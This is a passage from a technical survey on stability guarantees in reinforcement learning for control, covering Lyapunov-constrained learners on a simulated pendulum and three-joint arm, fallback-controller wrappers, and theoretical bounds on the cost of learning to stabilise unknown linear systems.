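
The methods so far tend to assume a controller that works from every state, which most machines don't have. Engineers usually have a linear law that works near the target. Furieri (2026), in *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers*, starts from such a law and proves that every controller that stabilises a system near its target, at an exponential rate, is the sum of a linear law and the output of a stable internal system. He tested the result on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole while steering its tip past two obstacles, training each controller from five random initialisations. A standard neural correction failed to converge in one run because of instability, and its cost rose severely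 in two others. The structured controller reached a lower training cost in fewer episodes.

This guarantee is local. It ensures that every controller visited during training has a region of attraction, but it does not specify the region's size, and an update may shrink it. Each learning trial on the cart started about two metres from the target, and the theorem does not ensure that this starting point lies inside the region. On a real machine, the guarantee covers the next trial only if the region is large enough to contain its starting point. Furieri leaves estimating and enlarging the region to separate methods.

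## Effects on first trials, recovery and worst trials

Perkins and Barto measured the effects of the descent constraint in ten simulated experiments, six on the pendulum and four on the three-joint arm. On each machine, some learners could choose only among control laws designed with a Lyapunov function, while others had more freedom and less built-in knowledge. The learning algorithm stayed the same, so differences between learners on one machine come mainly from the actions available to them.

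The algorithm was Sarsa(0.8), which shrinks a correction by a fifth for each step back in time. It kept its estimates in overlapping grids laid over the states, so experience in one state also changed the estimates for its neighbours. All ten experiments used an exploration rate of 0.1 and 25 runs, as in the swing-up experiment described earlier, but the runs on the other tasks were shorter. On the pendulum with random jolts, each run had 1,000 learning trials and 1,000 test trials. On the arm, each run went through the nine starting postures 1,000 times, with one learning trial and one test trial from each posture every time.

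The cost also depends on the machine. For the undisturbed pendulum, it is the time to the goal, with a cut-off at 900 seconds. For the jolted pendulum, each trial lasts 999 seconds, and the cost is the number of seconds that the rod spends more than about 30 degrees from upright. For the arm, the cost adds up the squared distance from the goal and the squared difference between the motor torque and the torque that holds the arm at the goal. Arm trials end after 250 seconds if the arm has not reached the goal. In two of the arm experiments, random disturbances proportional to joint speed also shift the joints.

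| Experiment | Actions open to the learner | Guarantee of arrival in learning trials | Guarantee of arrival in test trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, energy laws only | Energy-raising law at full or half torque | Yes | Yes |
| Pendulum, energy laws and torques | Both energy-raising laws, or constant full torque either way | Eventually, with probability 1 | None |
| Pendulum, torques only | Constant full torque either way | None | None |
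| Pendulum, least knowledge | Constant full torque either way, or a balancing law | None | None |
| Jolted pendulum, return laws | Three laws that bring the rod back to upright and differ only once it is there | Eventually, under any controller | Eventually, under any controller |
| Jolted pendulum, torques only | Full torque either way, or none | Eventually, under any controller | Eventually, under any controller |
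| Arm, wrapped laws | Base law, or four others that the wrapper overrides when L would not fall | Yes | Yes |
| Arm, unwrapped laws | The same five laws without the wrapper | Eventually, with probability 1 | None |
| Disturbed arm, wrapped laws | As for the undisturbed arm | Eventually, with probability 1 | Eventually, with probability 1 |
| Disturbed arm, unwrapped laws | As for the undisturbed arm | Eventually, with probability 1 | None |

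The first three pendulum learners also had help finishing the task. Once the rod's energy reached 2, the motor switched off and the rod coasted to the top. The learner with the least knowledge had to steer the rod into the tiny goal region on its own.

### The first ten trials

The next table gives average costs at the start of learning. For the arm, "first ten" means the first ten rounds, which is 90 learning trials and 90 test trials per run. The last column shows what a single hand-designed law achieves without learning.

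| Experiment | First ten, learning | First ten, test | One designed law alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, energy laws only | 25.4 | 25.4 | 24.8 |
| Pendulum, energy laws and torques | 35.8 | 70.7 | 24.8 |
| Pendulum, torques only | 62.1 | 222 | 24.8 |
| Pendulum, least knowledge | 317 | 584 | 24.8 |
| Jolted pendulum, return laws | 366 | 287 | about 570 |
| Jolted pendulum, torques only | 841 | 925 | about 570 |
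| Arm, wrapped laws | 478 | 445 | 434 |
| Arm, unwrapped laws | 806 | 2,219 | 434 |
| Disturbed arm, wrapped laws | 491 | 458 | 448 |
| Disturbed arm, unwrapped laws | 862 | 1,168 | 448 |

The pendulum learner restricted to energy-raising laws spent about four minutes on its first ten learning trials, while the learner with the least knowledge spent 53 minutes. The restricted learner had no information about which law to prefer, but either law would complete the task, so choosing at random added only 0.6 seconds per trial compared with using the full-strength law alone.

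The descent constraint accounts for only a small part of the 292-second difference between these two learners. Adding the constant torques, which removes the constraint, lengthened first trials by about 10 seconds. Removing the energy-raising laws added another 26. The last change, removing the rule that a rod with an energy of 2 can coast, added the remaining 255 seconds. That rule also comes from the energy analysis, so the comparison shows the value of stability knowledge, but most of the gain on first trials came from an easier target.

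The arm is a cleaner test of the constraint because both learners had the same five laws and the same goal. In the first learning trials, the learner without the wrapper had a cost 86 percent higher than the base law alone, while the learner with the wrapper had a cost 10 percent higher.

On the jolted pendulum, the learner with return laws did better than the best single law from the start. Its first learning trial had a cost of 523, against 848 for the learner with plain torques. Much of the learning happened within that first trial, because a 999-second trial contains more than 3,000 decisions. The return laws brought the rod back near upright, where the learner could practise balancing. This learner finished most of its learning within a few tens of trials. The learner with plain torques also had to discover how to swing the rod up, and it was still improving after 300 trials.

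Later work with other algorithms has also found that a stabilising component helps most at the start. In *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024) simulated a mobile robot whose learner stabilised the system in every learning episode, using its estimate of future cost as a Lyapunov function. Plain Sarsa never reached the target in their tests, and a modified version reached it only in some.

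*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) tests a wrapper that lets a trusted fallback controller take over from a policy trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. Copies of the policy saved at three stages of training on a benchmark pendulum reached the goal in 0, 0 and 77 percent of trials when run alone. With a conservative version of the wrapper, all three copies reached it in every trial. The learned policy contributed little at the earliest stage, when the fallback supplied 99.5 percent of the actions and the average score was almost the same as for the fallback alone (−372 against −373, where higher is better). With the latest copy, the fallback still supplied 88 percent of the actions, but the combination scored −215, well above either part alone.

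### Recovery after random actions

The earlier estimate of recovery time came from the gap between late learning trials and late test trials. That gap is available for all ten experiments. The table uses the last 1,000 trials of each kind for the undisturbed pendulum, the last 100 of each kind for the jolted pendulum and the last 100 rounds for the arm.

| Experiment | Late learning trials | Late test trials | Difference |
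|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, energy laws only | 21.2 | 21.0 | 0.2 |
| Pendulum, energy laws and torques | 21.0 | 19.8 | 1.2 |
| Pendulum, torques only | 21.4 | 19.5 | 1.9 |
| Pendulum, least knowledge | 22.3 | 18.7 | 3.6 |
| Jolted pendulum, return laws | 279 | 193 | 86 |
| Jolted pendulum, torques only | 301 | 203 | 98 |
| Arm, wrapped laws | 353 | 320 | 33 |
| Arm, unwrapped laws | 442 | 284 | 158 |
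| Disturbed arm, wrapped laws | 360 | 327 | 33 |
| Disturbed arm, unwrapped laws | 474 | 308 | 166 |

The difference depends partly on how many actions there are, because a random draw sometimes picks the action the learner would have chosen anyway. The learner with energy laws only and the learner with torques only each had two actions, so half of their random draws changed nothing, and each made about one real mistake per trial. That mistake added about 0.2 seconds for the energy-law learner and about 1.8 seconds for the torque learner. At worst, the energy-law learner pushes in the right direction with half the torque, while the torque learner may push against the motion for a full second.

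The arm is a clearer example of how the constraint limits the damage. Suppose the arm is almost at rest just short of its goal, and a random draw picks one of the two laws that fold it up. According to the equations of the designed laws, one second later the shoulder and the middle joint have each moved 27 degrees away from the goal and the outer joint 55 degrees, and all three are still moving outward. The Lyapunov function L has risen from nearly zero to about 10, half its value at the worst starting posture. The base law then needs more than three seconds to bring L back below 0.1. The wrapper prevents this because the base law replaces every command once L is below 0.1. Random actions therefore added 56 percent to the cost of a late trial for the unwrapped learner and 10 percent for the wrapped one.

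On the jolted pendulum, the two learners lost almost the same amount. The return laws differ only near upright, so choosing among them at random elsewhere changes nothing. Near upright, the learner that uses them has exactly the same choices as the other learner, and a random push can tip the rod out of balance just as easily. The designed laws shorten the return to upright after a fall but don't prevent the fall. A Lyapunov-based design protects a learner from its own exploration only in the states where it restricts what the learner may do.

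### The worst trial

The constraint had its largest effect on the worst trials.

| Experiment | Worst learning trial | Worst test trial |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, energy laws only | 34.6 | 35.2 |
| Pendulum, energy laws and torques | 80.9 | 900 (timeout) |
| Pendulum, torques only | 171 | 900 (timeout) |
| Pendulum, least knowledge | 900 (timeout) | 900 (timeout) |
| Jolted pendulum, return laws | 555 | 635 |
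| Jolted pendulum, torques only | 964 | 999 |
| Arm, wrapped laws | 2,525 | 2,412 |
| Arm, unwrapped laws | 7,920 | 244,510 |
| Disturbed arm, wrapped laws | 2,814 | 2,488 |
| Disturbed arm, unwrapped laws | 7,424 | 244,580 |

The pendulum learner that used only energy laws ran a million trials, half of them learning trials, across its 25 runs. The slowest trial took 35.2 seconds, about ten seconds longer than with the full-strength law alone. For the arm with wrapped laws, the longest trial lasted 11.7 seconds, far below the roughly 215 seconds the design allows.

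The unwrapped arm's worst test trial had about a hundred times the cost of the wrapped arm's worst. It ran for the full 250 seconds and accumulated nearly 1,000 units of cost per second, so every third of a second added as much cost as an entire ordinary late trial. No joint can be more than half a turn from its goal, so distance from the goal can account for at most 30 units per second. Almost all of the cost therefore came from the torque term.

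A single policy could fail this way from most of its starting postures. In the unwrapped arm's worst round of test trials, which tested one policy at one point in its training, the nine trials had an average cost of 161,710. No single trial had a cost above 244,510, so at least six of the nine must have gone badly wrong.

The same learner later outperformed the other in test trials, with a final average of 284 against 320. Its failures had almost certainly stopped by then, because a single failure on that scale among the last 22,500 test trials would have raised the average by about 11, and Perkins and Barto give a margin of error of 1.5. An engineer who looked only at the finished policy would see no sign of the earlier failures, even though they would already have happened on a physical arm.

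On the jolted pendulum, both learners had the same guarantee of eventually arriving, but their worst trials differed widely. With plain torques, the rod spent none of the 999 seconds near upright in some test trials, even after 200 learning trials. With return laws, the rod was near upright for more than a third of the time in the worst test trial.

### Why offering stabilising actions is not enough

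Including some actions that always work was not enough to make a learner safe. The pendulum learner with both energy laws and constant torques had such actions, as did the unwrapped arm learner, but neither had reliable test trials. The only learners that never timed out were those whose every action lowered L, with certainty or at least with some fixed probability.

The failures came from repeating the same motion until the cut-off. Early in training, a pendulum learner may rate constant torque in one direction best in every state, which sends the rod round the closed cycle mentioned earlier. The rod swings out to about 26 degrees and back, and could repeat this about 140 times before the cut-off. Its energy never rises above 0.10, one twentieth of what it needs. Nothing in a test trial can make the learner try the energy-raising law, even though that law is one of its available choices.

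In a learning trial, random actions break the loop. The updates also break it, because each second adds to the estimated cost of the repeated action until another action has a lower estimate. The learner with both energy laws and torques always reached the goal during learning. In the first ten test trials of each run, 10 of its 250 trials timed out. Those ten account for half of the 70.7-second average, and the other 240 averaged about 36 seconds, about the same as in learning trials. The typical early policy was therefore adequate, but a few could never reach the goal.

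Exploration protected the unwrapped arm learner even more. Its worst trial had a cost of 7,920 with exploration and 244,510 without it. Turning exploration off early to make the machine safer would have made the worst case about thirty times as bad. With the wrapped laws, turning exploration off made almost no difference to the worst trial.

Three of the arm's five laws would each bring it to the goal from any posture if used the whole time, but a learner that switches among them may still fail to arrive. Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024) point out in *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning* that switching arbitrarily between two policies that each reach a goal does not guarantee reaching it.

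A small example shows how this can happen. Let the state be a pair of numbers (x, y) with the target at (0, 0). Under one law the next state is (2y, 0), and under another it is (0, 2x). Either law used twice in a row brings any state to the target. But if the two laws alternate from (1, 0), starting with the second, the state moves to (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and its distance to the target doubles at every step. No function that is positive outside the target can drop by a fixed amount at each step under both laws, because this endless run would take it below zero. Requiring every law to lower the same function, as the wrapper on the arm does, prevents the problem.

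*An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) treats a closely related case, in which a baseline controller intervenes often at the start of training and gradually hands over control to a neural network. The paper analyzes the combination separately from the network alone. The high success rate that the baseline ensures during training may not persist once the network acts without it.

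Endless loops also occur on real equipment. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), policies trained in simulation had to swing up a pendulum mounted on a moving cart until it was close enough to the top for a separate controller to balance it. Several policies that performed satisfactorily in simulation failed in the laboratory. In one test, the pendulum swung for 200 seconds without entering the region where the balancing controller could take over.

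### The price in final performance

In late test trials, the pendulum learner restricted to energy laws took 21.0 seconds, compared with 18.7 for the learner with the least knowledge. The arm learner's final cost was 320 with the wrapper and 284 without it, or 327 and 308 with disturbances. The constrained learners were therefore 6 to 13 percent worse at the end, but still better than the designed laws alone, which took 24.8 seconds on the pendulum and had a cost of 434 on the undisturbed arm.

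For the pendulum, most of the extra time comes from the ban on pushing against the motion just before the rod reverses direction. The learner with only torques could push this way and finished in 19.5 seconds.

The coasting rule accounts for the further 0.8 seconds between that learner and the one with the least knowledge. With an energy of exactly 2, the rod takes 5.5 seconds to coast from horizontal into the goal region, about a quarter of a trial. The learner with the least knowledge could keep accelerating and brake at the end. The coasting rule saved the most time at the start but would have slowed this learner later.

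A larger set of actions did not always help, either. The learner with energy laws and torques had every action available to the torque-only learner, but after 20,000 learning trials it was 0.3 seconds slower in tests.

The disadvantage of constraining the learner appears only when exploration stops. In late learning trials, the learner with energy laws only took 21.2 seconds, faster than the learner with the least knowledge (22.3) and within 0.2 seconds of the fastest, and the wrapped arm's cost was 89 units lower than the unwrapped one's. On a machine that has to keep exploring, for instance because its load changes, the constrained learner would have remained as good or better. If exploration stops, the learner with the least knowledge saves 2.3 seconds per trial on the pendulum, but it needs almost 1,300 test trials at its final level to make up the time it lost in its first ten learning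 trials.

Perkins and colleagues had seen the same pattern in tests in 2000 using Q-learning, with 20 runs of 100,000 learning trials each. Late in training, their freest learner took about as long per learning trial as the designed law alone, regardless of the share of steps it controlled. With exploration switched off, it was about 6 percent faster than the designed law.

On the jolted pendulum, Perkins and Barto found that using return laws did not worsen final performance. The learner with return laws ended at 193 and the learner with plain torques at 203, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Bringing the rod back to upright at the right energy is close to what a good controller would do anyway, so the restriction ruled out little that was useful.

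How much a descent constraint limits performance therefore depends on whether the best behaviour would violate it. The constraint would exclude nothing useful if L were the optimal value function, but the pendulum's energy is only a rough substitute. The method in *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees* comes closer, since it checks progress against the learner's estimate of future reward and hands control to a trusted policy when it finds none. Osinenko and colleagues found that in six simulated environments their learner improved much faster than standard algorithms and performed as well or better by the end.

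In other experiments, the effect on performance varied by task. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *LC-SAC*, penalised a deep reinforcement learning algorithm whenever its actions would raise an estimated Lyapunov function, which discouraged such actions but did not rule them out. On tasks where a simulated drone or cart-pole had to settle at a point, the penalised learners matched or beat the ordinary ones, and their results varied much less. On tasks that required aggressive manoeuvres to follow a path, they performed somewhat worse than the ordinary ones.

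*Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) compares learners that may use any action with learners restricted to a set of relevant actions that changes with the state. On a simulated two-dimensional drone, most of the restricted learners reached the highest final reward, and the unrestricted learner converged much more slowly. On a task with a power limit, an unrestricted learner finished slightly ahead of one of the restricted versions by using actions that almost all lay outside the permitted set.

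### Known dynamics and small action sets

Perkins and Barto ran all ten of their experiments in simulation, and the designed laws used the same equations as the simulator. They acknowledge that a designer could then do all the learning offline, where no trial can harm anything. The experiments are therefore preparation for the harder case, in which a machine learns on its own hardware and differs from its model. The cart-pole policies that failed in the laboratory show how large that difference can be, but they had no descent constraint, so they give no direct evidence of how a constrained learner would perform.

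The worst-case figures also cover a narrow range of conditions. Every trial on the undisturbed pendulum started with it hanging at rest, and the arm always started at rest in one of nine postures. A machine that someone bumps mid-movement could start from a state that no trial covered.

The learners chose among two to five control laws and, except on the jolted pendulum, committed to each choice for a full second. Having so few laws suits the method, since a designer can check them one by one. The one-second commitment affects the comparison, because applying the wrong torque for that long does more harm than a brief error. A learner that could revise its choice many times a second might recover more easily from random actions, with or without a Lyapunov function. The experiments used a single exploration rate, 0.1, and a different rate would change the size of every gap between learning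 and test trials.

No learner in the arm experiments started from scratch, because constant torques had failed in pilot runs. Perkins and Barto also tried a controller based on a linear approximation, which worked only from a fairly small set of nearby states, and they note that algorithms built for continuous actions might do better. They gave the designed laws to both learners, so the difference between 2,412 and 244,510 measures the value of the guarantee to a learner that already had good controllers to choose from. The pilot runs give no cost for a learner without such controllers, because it did not finish the task.

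## What it costs to learn to stabilise a system from scratch

Theorists have studied learning from scratch on systems simpler than the arm, where they can prove how much it must cost. Their *learn-to-stabilise problem* starts with a system whose equations the learner does not know and for which nobody has supplied a stabilising controller. The learner has to find one from what it observes. Most of the proofs concern linear systems, which follow

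xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ.

The state x is a list of n numbers, where n is the dimension of the system. The learner chooses the commands u, and w is a disturbance. The matrix A, an n-by-n table of numbers, determines what the system does by itself, and the matrix B determines how it responds to commands. Both matrices are unknown to the learner.

### Growth while the learner is still learning

Suppose first that the state is a single number that doubles at every step without control, xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + buₜ, and that the learner does not know whether b is 1 or −1. At x = 1, a learner that guesses b = 1 commands −2 to bring the state to zero. If b is −1, the state jumps to 4 instead. This reveals b, so the learner can command 8 and bring the state to zero at the next step, one step later than if it had guessed correctly.

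A system with more dimensions takes longer to learn. In n dimensions, the matrix A contains n² unknown numbers, and each step gives the learner only n numbers, the components of the next state, so without other information the learner needs at least n steps to determine A. If the deviation doubles at each step, a deviation of one millimetre grows over n steps to about a metre in ten dimensions (a factor of 1,024) and to more than a kilometre in twenty (a factor of 1,048,576).

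A real motor has limited force, so it cannot bring the state back once the deviation is too large. Suppose the doubling system has b = 1 and commands are limited to the range from −1 to 1. At x = 1, the strongest command only holds the state where it is, and beyond that point the state grows whatever the controller does. Without control, a deviation of 0.001 reaches 0.512 after nine steps, which the motor can still correct, and 1.024 after ten, which it cannot. A learner that finishes identifying the system at the tenth step therefore has an accurate model but can no longer stabilise the system.

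The growth compounds only if the trial continues. If someone resets the state to near zero after every step, n separate trials give the same information and the deviation never more than doubles. Hu, Wierman and Qu (2022), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory*, distinguish methods that learn from many trials with resets from methods that must learn in one uninterrupted trial. A drone in free flight has to learn in one uninterrupted trial, which is harder.

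### Proofs that some systems are always expensive

Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that for every learning algorithm there is a linear system on which its regret grows exponentially with the size of the system, even without disturbances. *Regret* is the learner's total cost minus the cost of the best controller in a reference class, chosen with hindsight. The result applies to a learner that gets one trial, with no resets, no simulator and no stabilising controller.

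The proof fills A with random numbers and gives the learner a separate command for each component of the state, so that xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + uₜ. A controller that knew A could command −Ax and stop the system in one step. The learner can predict how A acts only on directions that its earlier states and commands have covered. Part of the state always lies in a new direction, and the learner cannot predict or cancel A's effect on that part. With high probability, the squared length of this unexplored part at least doubles at every step, for a number of steps equal to one-eighth of the dimension. In 160 dimensions, it reaches at least 2¹⁹, or about 520,000, by the twentieth step. The cost includes this squared length, so it is at least as large.

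Chen and Hazan also designed an algorithm that nearly matches the bound. It sends commands through one channel at a time, increasing them exponentially so that the effect of each command is much larger than what remains of the earlier ones. From the responses it estimates A and B, computes a stabilising controller and lets the state settle. It then starts to optimise, and from that point its regret grows more slowly than time. The regret from start-up, averaged over the whole trial, approaches zero as the trial gets longer, but this doesn't help if the machine breaks during start-up. Whether a learner could achieve the same regret with smaller commands remained an open question.

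Learning can also be slow on systems whose state does not grow exponentially by itself. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) examines how many samples, or observed steps, a learner needs on such systems before it can output a stabilising controller. For some of them, this number grows exponentially with the system's dimension, even though the learner may explore with any inputs that stay within a limit on average energy.

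The difficulty comes from *underactuation*, which means having fewer commands than state variables. Tsiamis and colleagues illustrate it with a chain. The command moves the variable at one end, and each variable passes a fraction μ of its value to the next. The variable at the far end keeps its value from step to step and picks up random disturbances, so it drifts unless the controller corrects it through the chain. A learner that knows everything except whether the final link is positive or negative must still find that sign, because a controller designed for the wrong sign cannot stabilise the system. With μ = 0.5 and ten variables, a push shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size by the time it reaches the far end, where the disturbances make it hard to detect.

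If pushes and disturbances both have a variance of 1, the bound for this chain is about 249,000 samples for 95 percent confidence. For a chain of twenty variables, it is about 260 billion. At a hundred samples per second, collecting that many would take 41 minutes for the shorter chain and 83 years for the longer one. Pushes ten times as strong would cut both bounds by a factor of 100, but a cautious engineer would avoid strong pushes on an unknown machine.

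The exponent depends on the *controllability index*, the number of steps the commands need to steer the state in every direction. For the chain, it equals the number of variables. For a pendulum near upright, or an arm with a motor at every joint, it is 2, because torque changes the velocity and velocity changes the angle. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that if the links have some minimum strength, the number of samples needed grows at most exponentially with this index. If the index grows no faster than the logarithm of the dimension, a number of samples polynomial in the dimension is enough. If links can be arbitrarily weak, no finite number is enough for every system, because the learner may need arbitrarily long to detect the sign of a weak link.

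Their lower bound relies on disturbances that reach only the far end of the chain, so the disturbances give the learner no information about the other links. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, showed that learning to stabilise a system can be just as hard when disturbances affect every variable and the system is easy to identify.

Their argument uses pairs of systems that no single controller can stabilise. A simple example is xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + uₜ and xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ − uₜ. Under the control law u = kx, each step multiplies the state by 2 + k in the first system and by 2 − k in the second. The first is stable only for k between −3 and −1, and the second only for k between 1 and 3, so no k works for both. A single nonzero input is enough to tell these two systems apart. Zeng and colleagues construct pairs with the same conflict that differ in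 only one entry of B, by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows.

In one such pair with ten dimensions, one variable triples at every step, the links have strength 0.5, and the systems differ by only 0.002. If the pushes and disturbances have equal variances, the bound is about a million samples for 95 percent confidence, and about a trillion in twenty dimensions. A variable that triples at every step would destroy any machine long before a learner could collect that much data in one trial. The bound applies to controllers that multiply the current state by fixed numbers.

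Zeng and colleagues also simulated a learner that was given every number in the system except one. It estimated the missing number by least squares and designed a controller from the estimate. They ran 200 experiments for each dimension, and the trial length needed for 90 percent of them to produce a stabilising controller grew exponentially with the dimension. The stabilising controllers for these systems also contain numbers that grow exponentially with the dimension, which helps explain why a tiny error in the model matters so much.

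Starting with a stabilising controller keeps the state bounded during data collection, but the learner may still need a great deal of data. *The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (Lee, Ziemann and colleagues, 2023) assumes that such a controller runs throughout data collection and gives a lower bound on how far the learned controller's cost exceeds the best possible cost. This bound is inversely proportional to the number of data points, but for some classes of systems it grows exponentially with the system's dimension.

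### Learning only the unstable part

The lower bounds are for the worst systems, which can be unusual. A linear system normally has n *modes*, patterns in the state that each grow or shrink by a fixed factor per step. In Chen and Hazan's random construction, a standard result about large random matrices implies that about 97 percent of the modes grow. Many large systems have only a few modes that grow, and the rest die out. A learner that only has to stabilise the system doesn't need to know anything about the modes that die out.

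Hu and colleagues' method first lets the system run without commands. The unstable part of the state grows and the stable part shrinks, so the state soon lies almost entirely in the unstable part. If there are k unstable modes, the learner uses the next k states to find the directions they occupy and fits a k-by-k model of the unstable part. It then applies one input through each command channel to measure the effect on the unstable part. The controller acts only once every few steps, so that any disturbance it causes in the stable part can die away in between.

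The procedure takes a number of steps proportional to k log n. If it took exactly k log₂ n steps, a 20-dimensional system with two unstable modes that double at each step would need about nine, and the deviation would grow by a factor of 400 instead of a million. The actual number depends on constants that differ between systems.

Hu and colleagues prove this for systems without disturbances that have as many commands as unstable modes. Their proof also requires the stable modes to shrink quickly relative to the growth of the unstable ones. If the two unstable modes grow by factors of 2 and 1.5 per step, every stable mode must shrink to less than 0.375 of its size at each step. A vibration that loses 10 percent of its size per step would violate this condition, although the researchers believe a better proof could relax it.

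*Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory under Stochastic Noise* (Zhang, Nakahira and Qu, 2024) extended the approach to systems with random disturbances and fewer commands than unstable modes. Its condition on the stable modes is looser, with a limit of 0.5 in the same example. The learner has to know the number of unstable modes or an upper bound on it.

In simulation on a random system with 128 dimensions, four unstable modes and three commands, neither Chen and Hazan's algorithm nor a classical adaptive controller could begin to stabilise the system in the first 128 steps. The new method stabilised it in far fewer steps, and sooner than the earlier method of Hu and colleagues. The growth before stabilisation still rises exponentially with the number of unstable modes, so it remains as large as the lower bounds predict when most modes are unstable.

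### Why policy gradients need a stabilising start

Unlike the methods above, which estimate a model and design a controller from it, *policy-gradient* methods adjust the controller's parameters directly, in small steps that lower the cost. Toso, Ye and Anderson (2025), in *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation*, credit 2018 work with showing that this procedure finds the best controller for linear-quadratic problems like the one behind the arm's base law. The proof assumes that the learner starts with a stabilising controller.

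The doubling system shows why. Under u = kx, the state multiplies by 2 + k at each step, and the total cost from x₀ is

x₀²(1 + k²) / (1 − (2 + k)²)

if k lies between −3 and −1. For any other k the sum is infinite. A learner that starts at k = 0 finds an infinite cost there and at every nearby k, so it cannot tell which direction is better. Stopping each trial after 20 steps makes the cost finite, but at k = 0 it is about 370 billion times the cost of the first step.

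With a discount factor γ, the cost is finite whenever γ(2 + k)² is less than 1, which at k = 0 means any γ below 0.25. *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) uses this in a method called discount annealing. The learner starts with no control and a discount factor small enough to make the cost finite. It improves the controller by policy gradients until it is nearly optimal for that γ. The improved controller has a finite cost for a somewhat larger γ, so the learner raises γ and repeats until γ reaches 1.

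The table follows the doubling system through three stages, with equal weights on squared state and squared effort.

| Discount factor γ | Best k at this γ | Factor by which the state multiplies per step | Next γ must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning yet | 0 | 2.00 | below 0.25 |
| 0.2 | −0.62 | 1.38 | below 0.52 |
| 0.5 | −1.28 | 0.72 | at most 1 |
| 1 | −1.62 | 0.38 | learning ends |

The controller becomes stabilising during the second stage. The learner cannot calculate the next γ in advance because the safe increase depends on the system's unknown dynamics, so the algorithm searches for a value at which the current controller's cost is still acceptable.

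Discount annealing removes the mathematical need for a stabilising initial controller, but the physical state still grows. At γ = 0.2 and k = 0, the state has grown by a factor of 1,024 after ten steps, yet the discounted cost of that step is only about a tenth of the cost of the first. The cost the learner receives therefore looks harmless while the machine is far outside its working range. For this reason the method depends on short trials and resets, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its ability to avoid exponential growth to the use of many trials.

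Toso and colleagues report that, in the version with an explicit rule for raising γ, the number of samples grows with the square of the dimension. They reduce it by first learning the directions that belong to the unstable modes and then running the same stages on those directions alone. A controller that reacts only to the unstable part of the state, measured along suitable directions, does not change how fast the stable modes die out, so stabilising the small system stabilises the whole. For 128 dimensions and four unstable modes, these stages need about 1,000 times fewer samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their proof also covers systems whose modes do not separate cleanly, which the proofs of Hu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do not.

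### From linear systems to machines

Most machines behave almost like linear systems close to an equilibrium, so deviations there grow as the theory describes. For the pendulum near upright, the deviation grows by a factor of up to 2.7 per second. If the rod starts at rest one degree from upright with the motor off, after about 2.6 seconds it is moving away too fast for the motor to stop it. A learner that acts once a second has three chances to choose the right torque before then.

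The growth then stops, unlike in a linear system, because the rod falls and its speed stays limited. The learner loses some time by not knowing how to balance the rod, but it can swing the rod up again. For a walking robot, the same growth ends in a fall, which may cause damage, and someone has to stand the robot up again. Resetting the robot after a fall also changes which theory applies, because the exponential regret bound assumes one uninterrupted trial.

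Perkins and Barto's least-informed pendulum learner started slowly and had to search for a tiny goal region, a problem that doesn't arise in the linear proofs. The bounds do not explain its slow start, because the pendulum has only two dimensions and each trial restarted from rest. The sample bound for underactuated systems also does not explain why constant torques failed on Perkins and Barto's arm, because the arm's controllability index is 2.

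*Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* also proves that discount annealing works for smooth nonlinear systems near an equilibrium. For the pendulum, this could produce a controller that balances it near upright, but the learner would still have to find a way to swing it up from hanging.

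## Supplying stability knowledge as a reward term or a starting controller

Many engineers use stability knowledge to bias the learner without restricting its actions, a middle course between learning from scratch and allowing only actions that lower a Lyapunov function. They may add a reward term that penalises increases in an energy-like function, or start the learner from a controller that already works. In both cases the learner can still take a destabilising action at any step, so the protection during training depends on how strong the bias is and how soon it takes effect.

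### Charging the learner for a rising Lyapunov function

*Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues, 2022) starts with an ordinary running cost, ℓ = Q(x) + R(u), where Q grows with distance from the target and R with effort. The learner minimises the discounted total. A small discount factor γ makes learning easier and reduces the data needed, but it can also make the best policy unstable. In the doubling system described earlier, xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + uₜ with cost x² + u², a learner with γ = 0 counts only the current step's cost. Its command cannot change the current x, so the best choice is u = 0, and the state doubles at each step.

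To find how large γ must be, let V(x) be the lowest discounted cost achievable from x, and suppose V(x) is at most C times Q(x) in every state. The constant C measures how hard the system is to bring back. Under the best policy V(x) = ℓ + γV(x′), where x′ is the next state. Rearranging this gives

V(x′) − V(x) = [−ℓ + (1 − γ)V(x)] / γ ≤ [−1 + (1 − γ)C] Q(x) / γ.

The right-hand side is negative whenever γ exceeds 1 − 1/C. V then falls at every step, so it is a Lyapunov function and the policy stabilises the system. This condition requires a discount factor above 0.95 when C = 20 and above 0.99 when C = 100. It is sufficient but not necessary. For the doubling system it requires γ above 0.75, but the best policy stabilises the system once γ exceeds one third.

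Learned policies are rarely optimal. If a policy's cost exceeds the optimum by at most δQ(x), the stability condition becomes C + δ < 1/(1 − γ). With C = 20 and γ = 0.95, the right side is 20, so the condition fails even for an optimal policy (δ = 0).

Westenbroek and colleagues add W(x′) − W(x) to the cost of each step, where W is a candidate control Lyapunov function that the designer derives from an approximate model. An action that lowers W then reduces the immediate cost, so even a learner with γ = 0 has a reason to move towards the target. The stability condition keeps its form, but a new constant replaces C. This constant can be zero or negative because the reshaped cost can be negative, and it is at most zero if, from every state, some action lowers W by at least the running cost of that step. The optimal policy then stabilises the system at every discount factor, and at γ = 0.95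 a learned policy may exceed the optimal reshaped cost by almost 20Q(x) and still stabilise the system.

The doubling system shows what happens when W is less than ideal.

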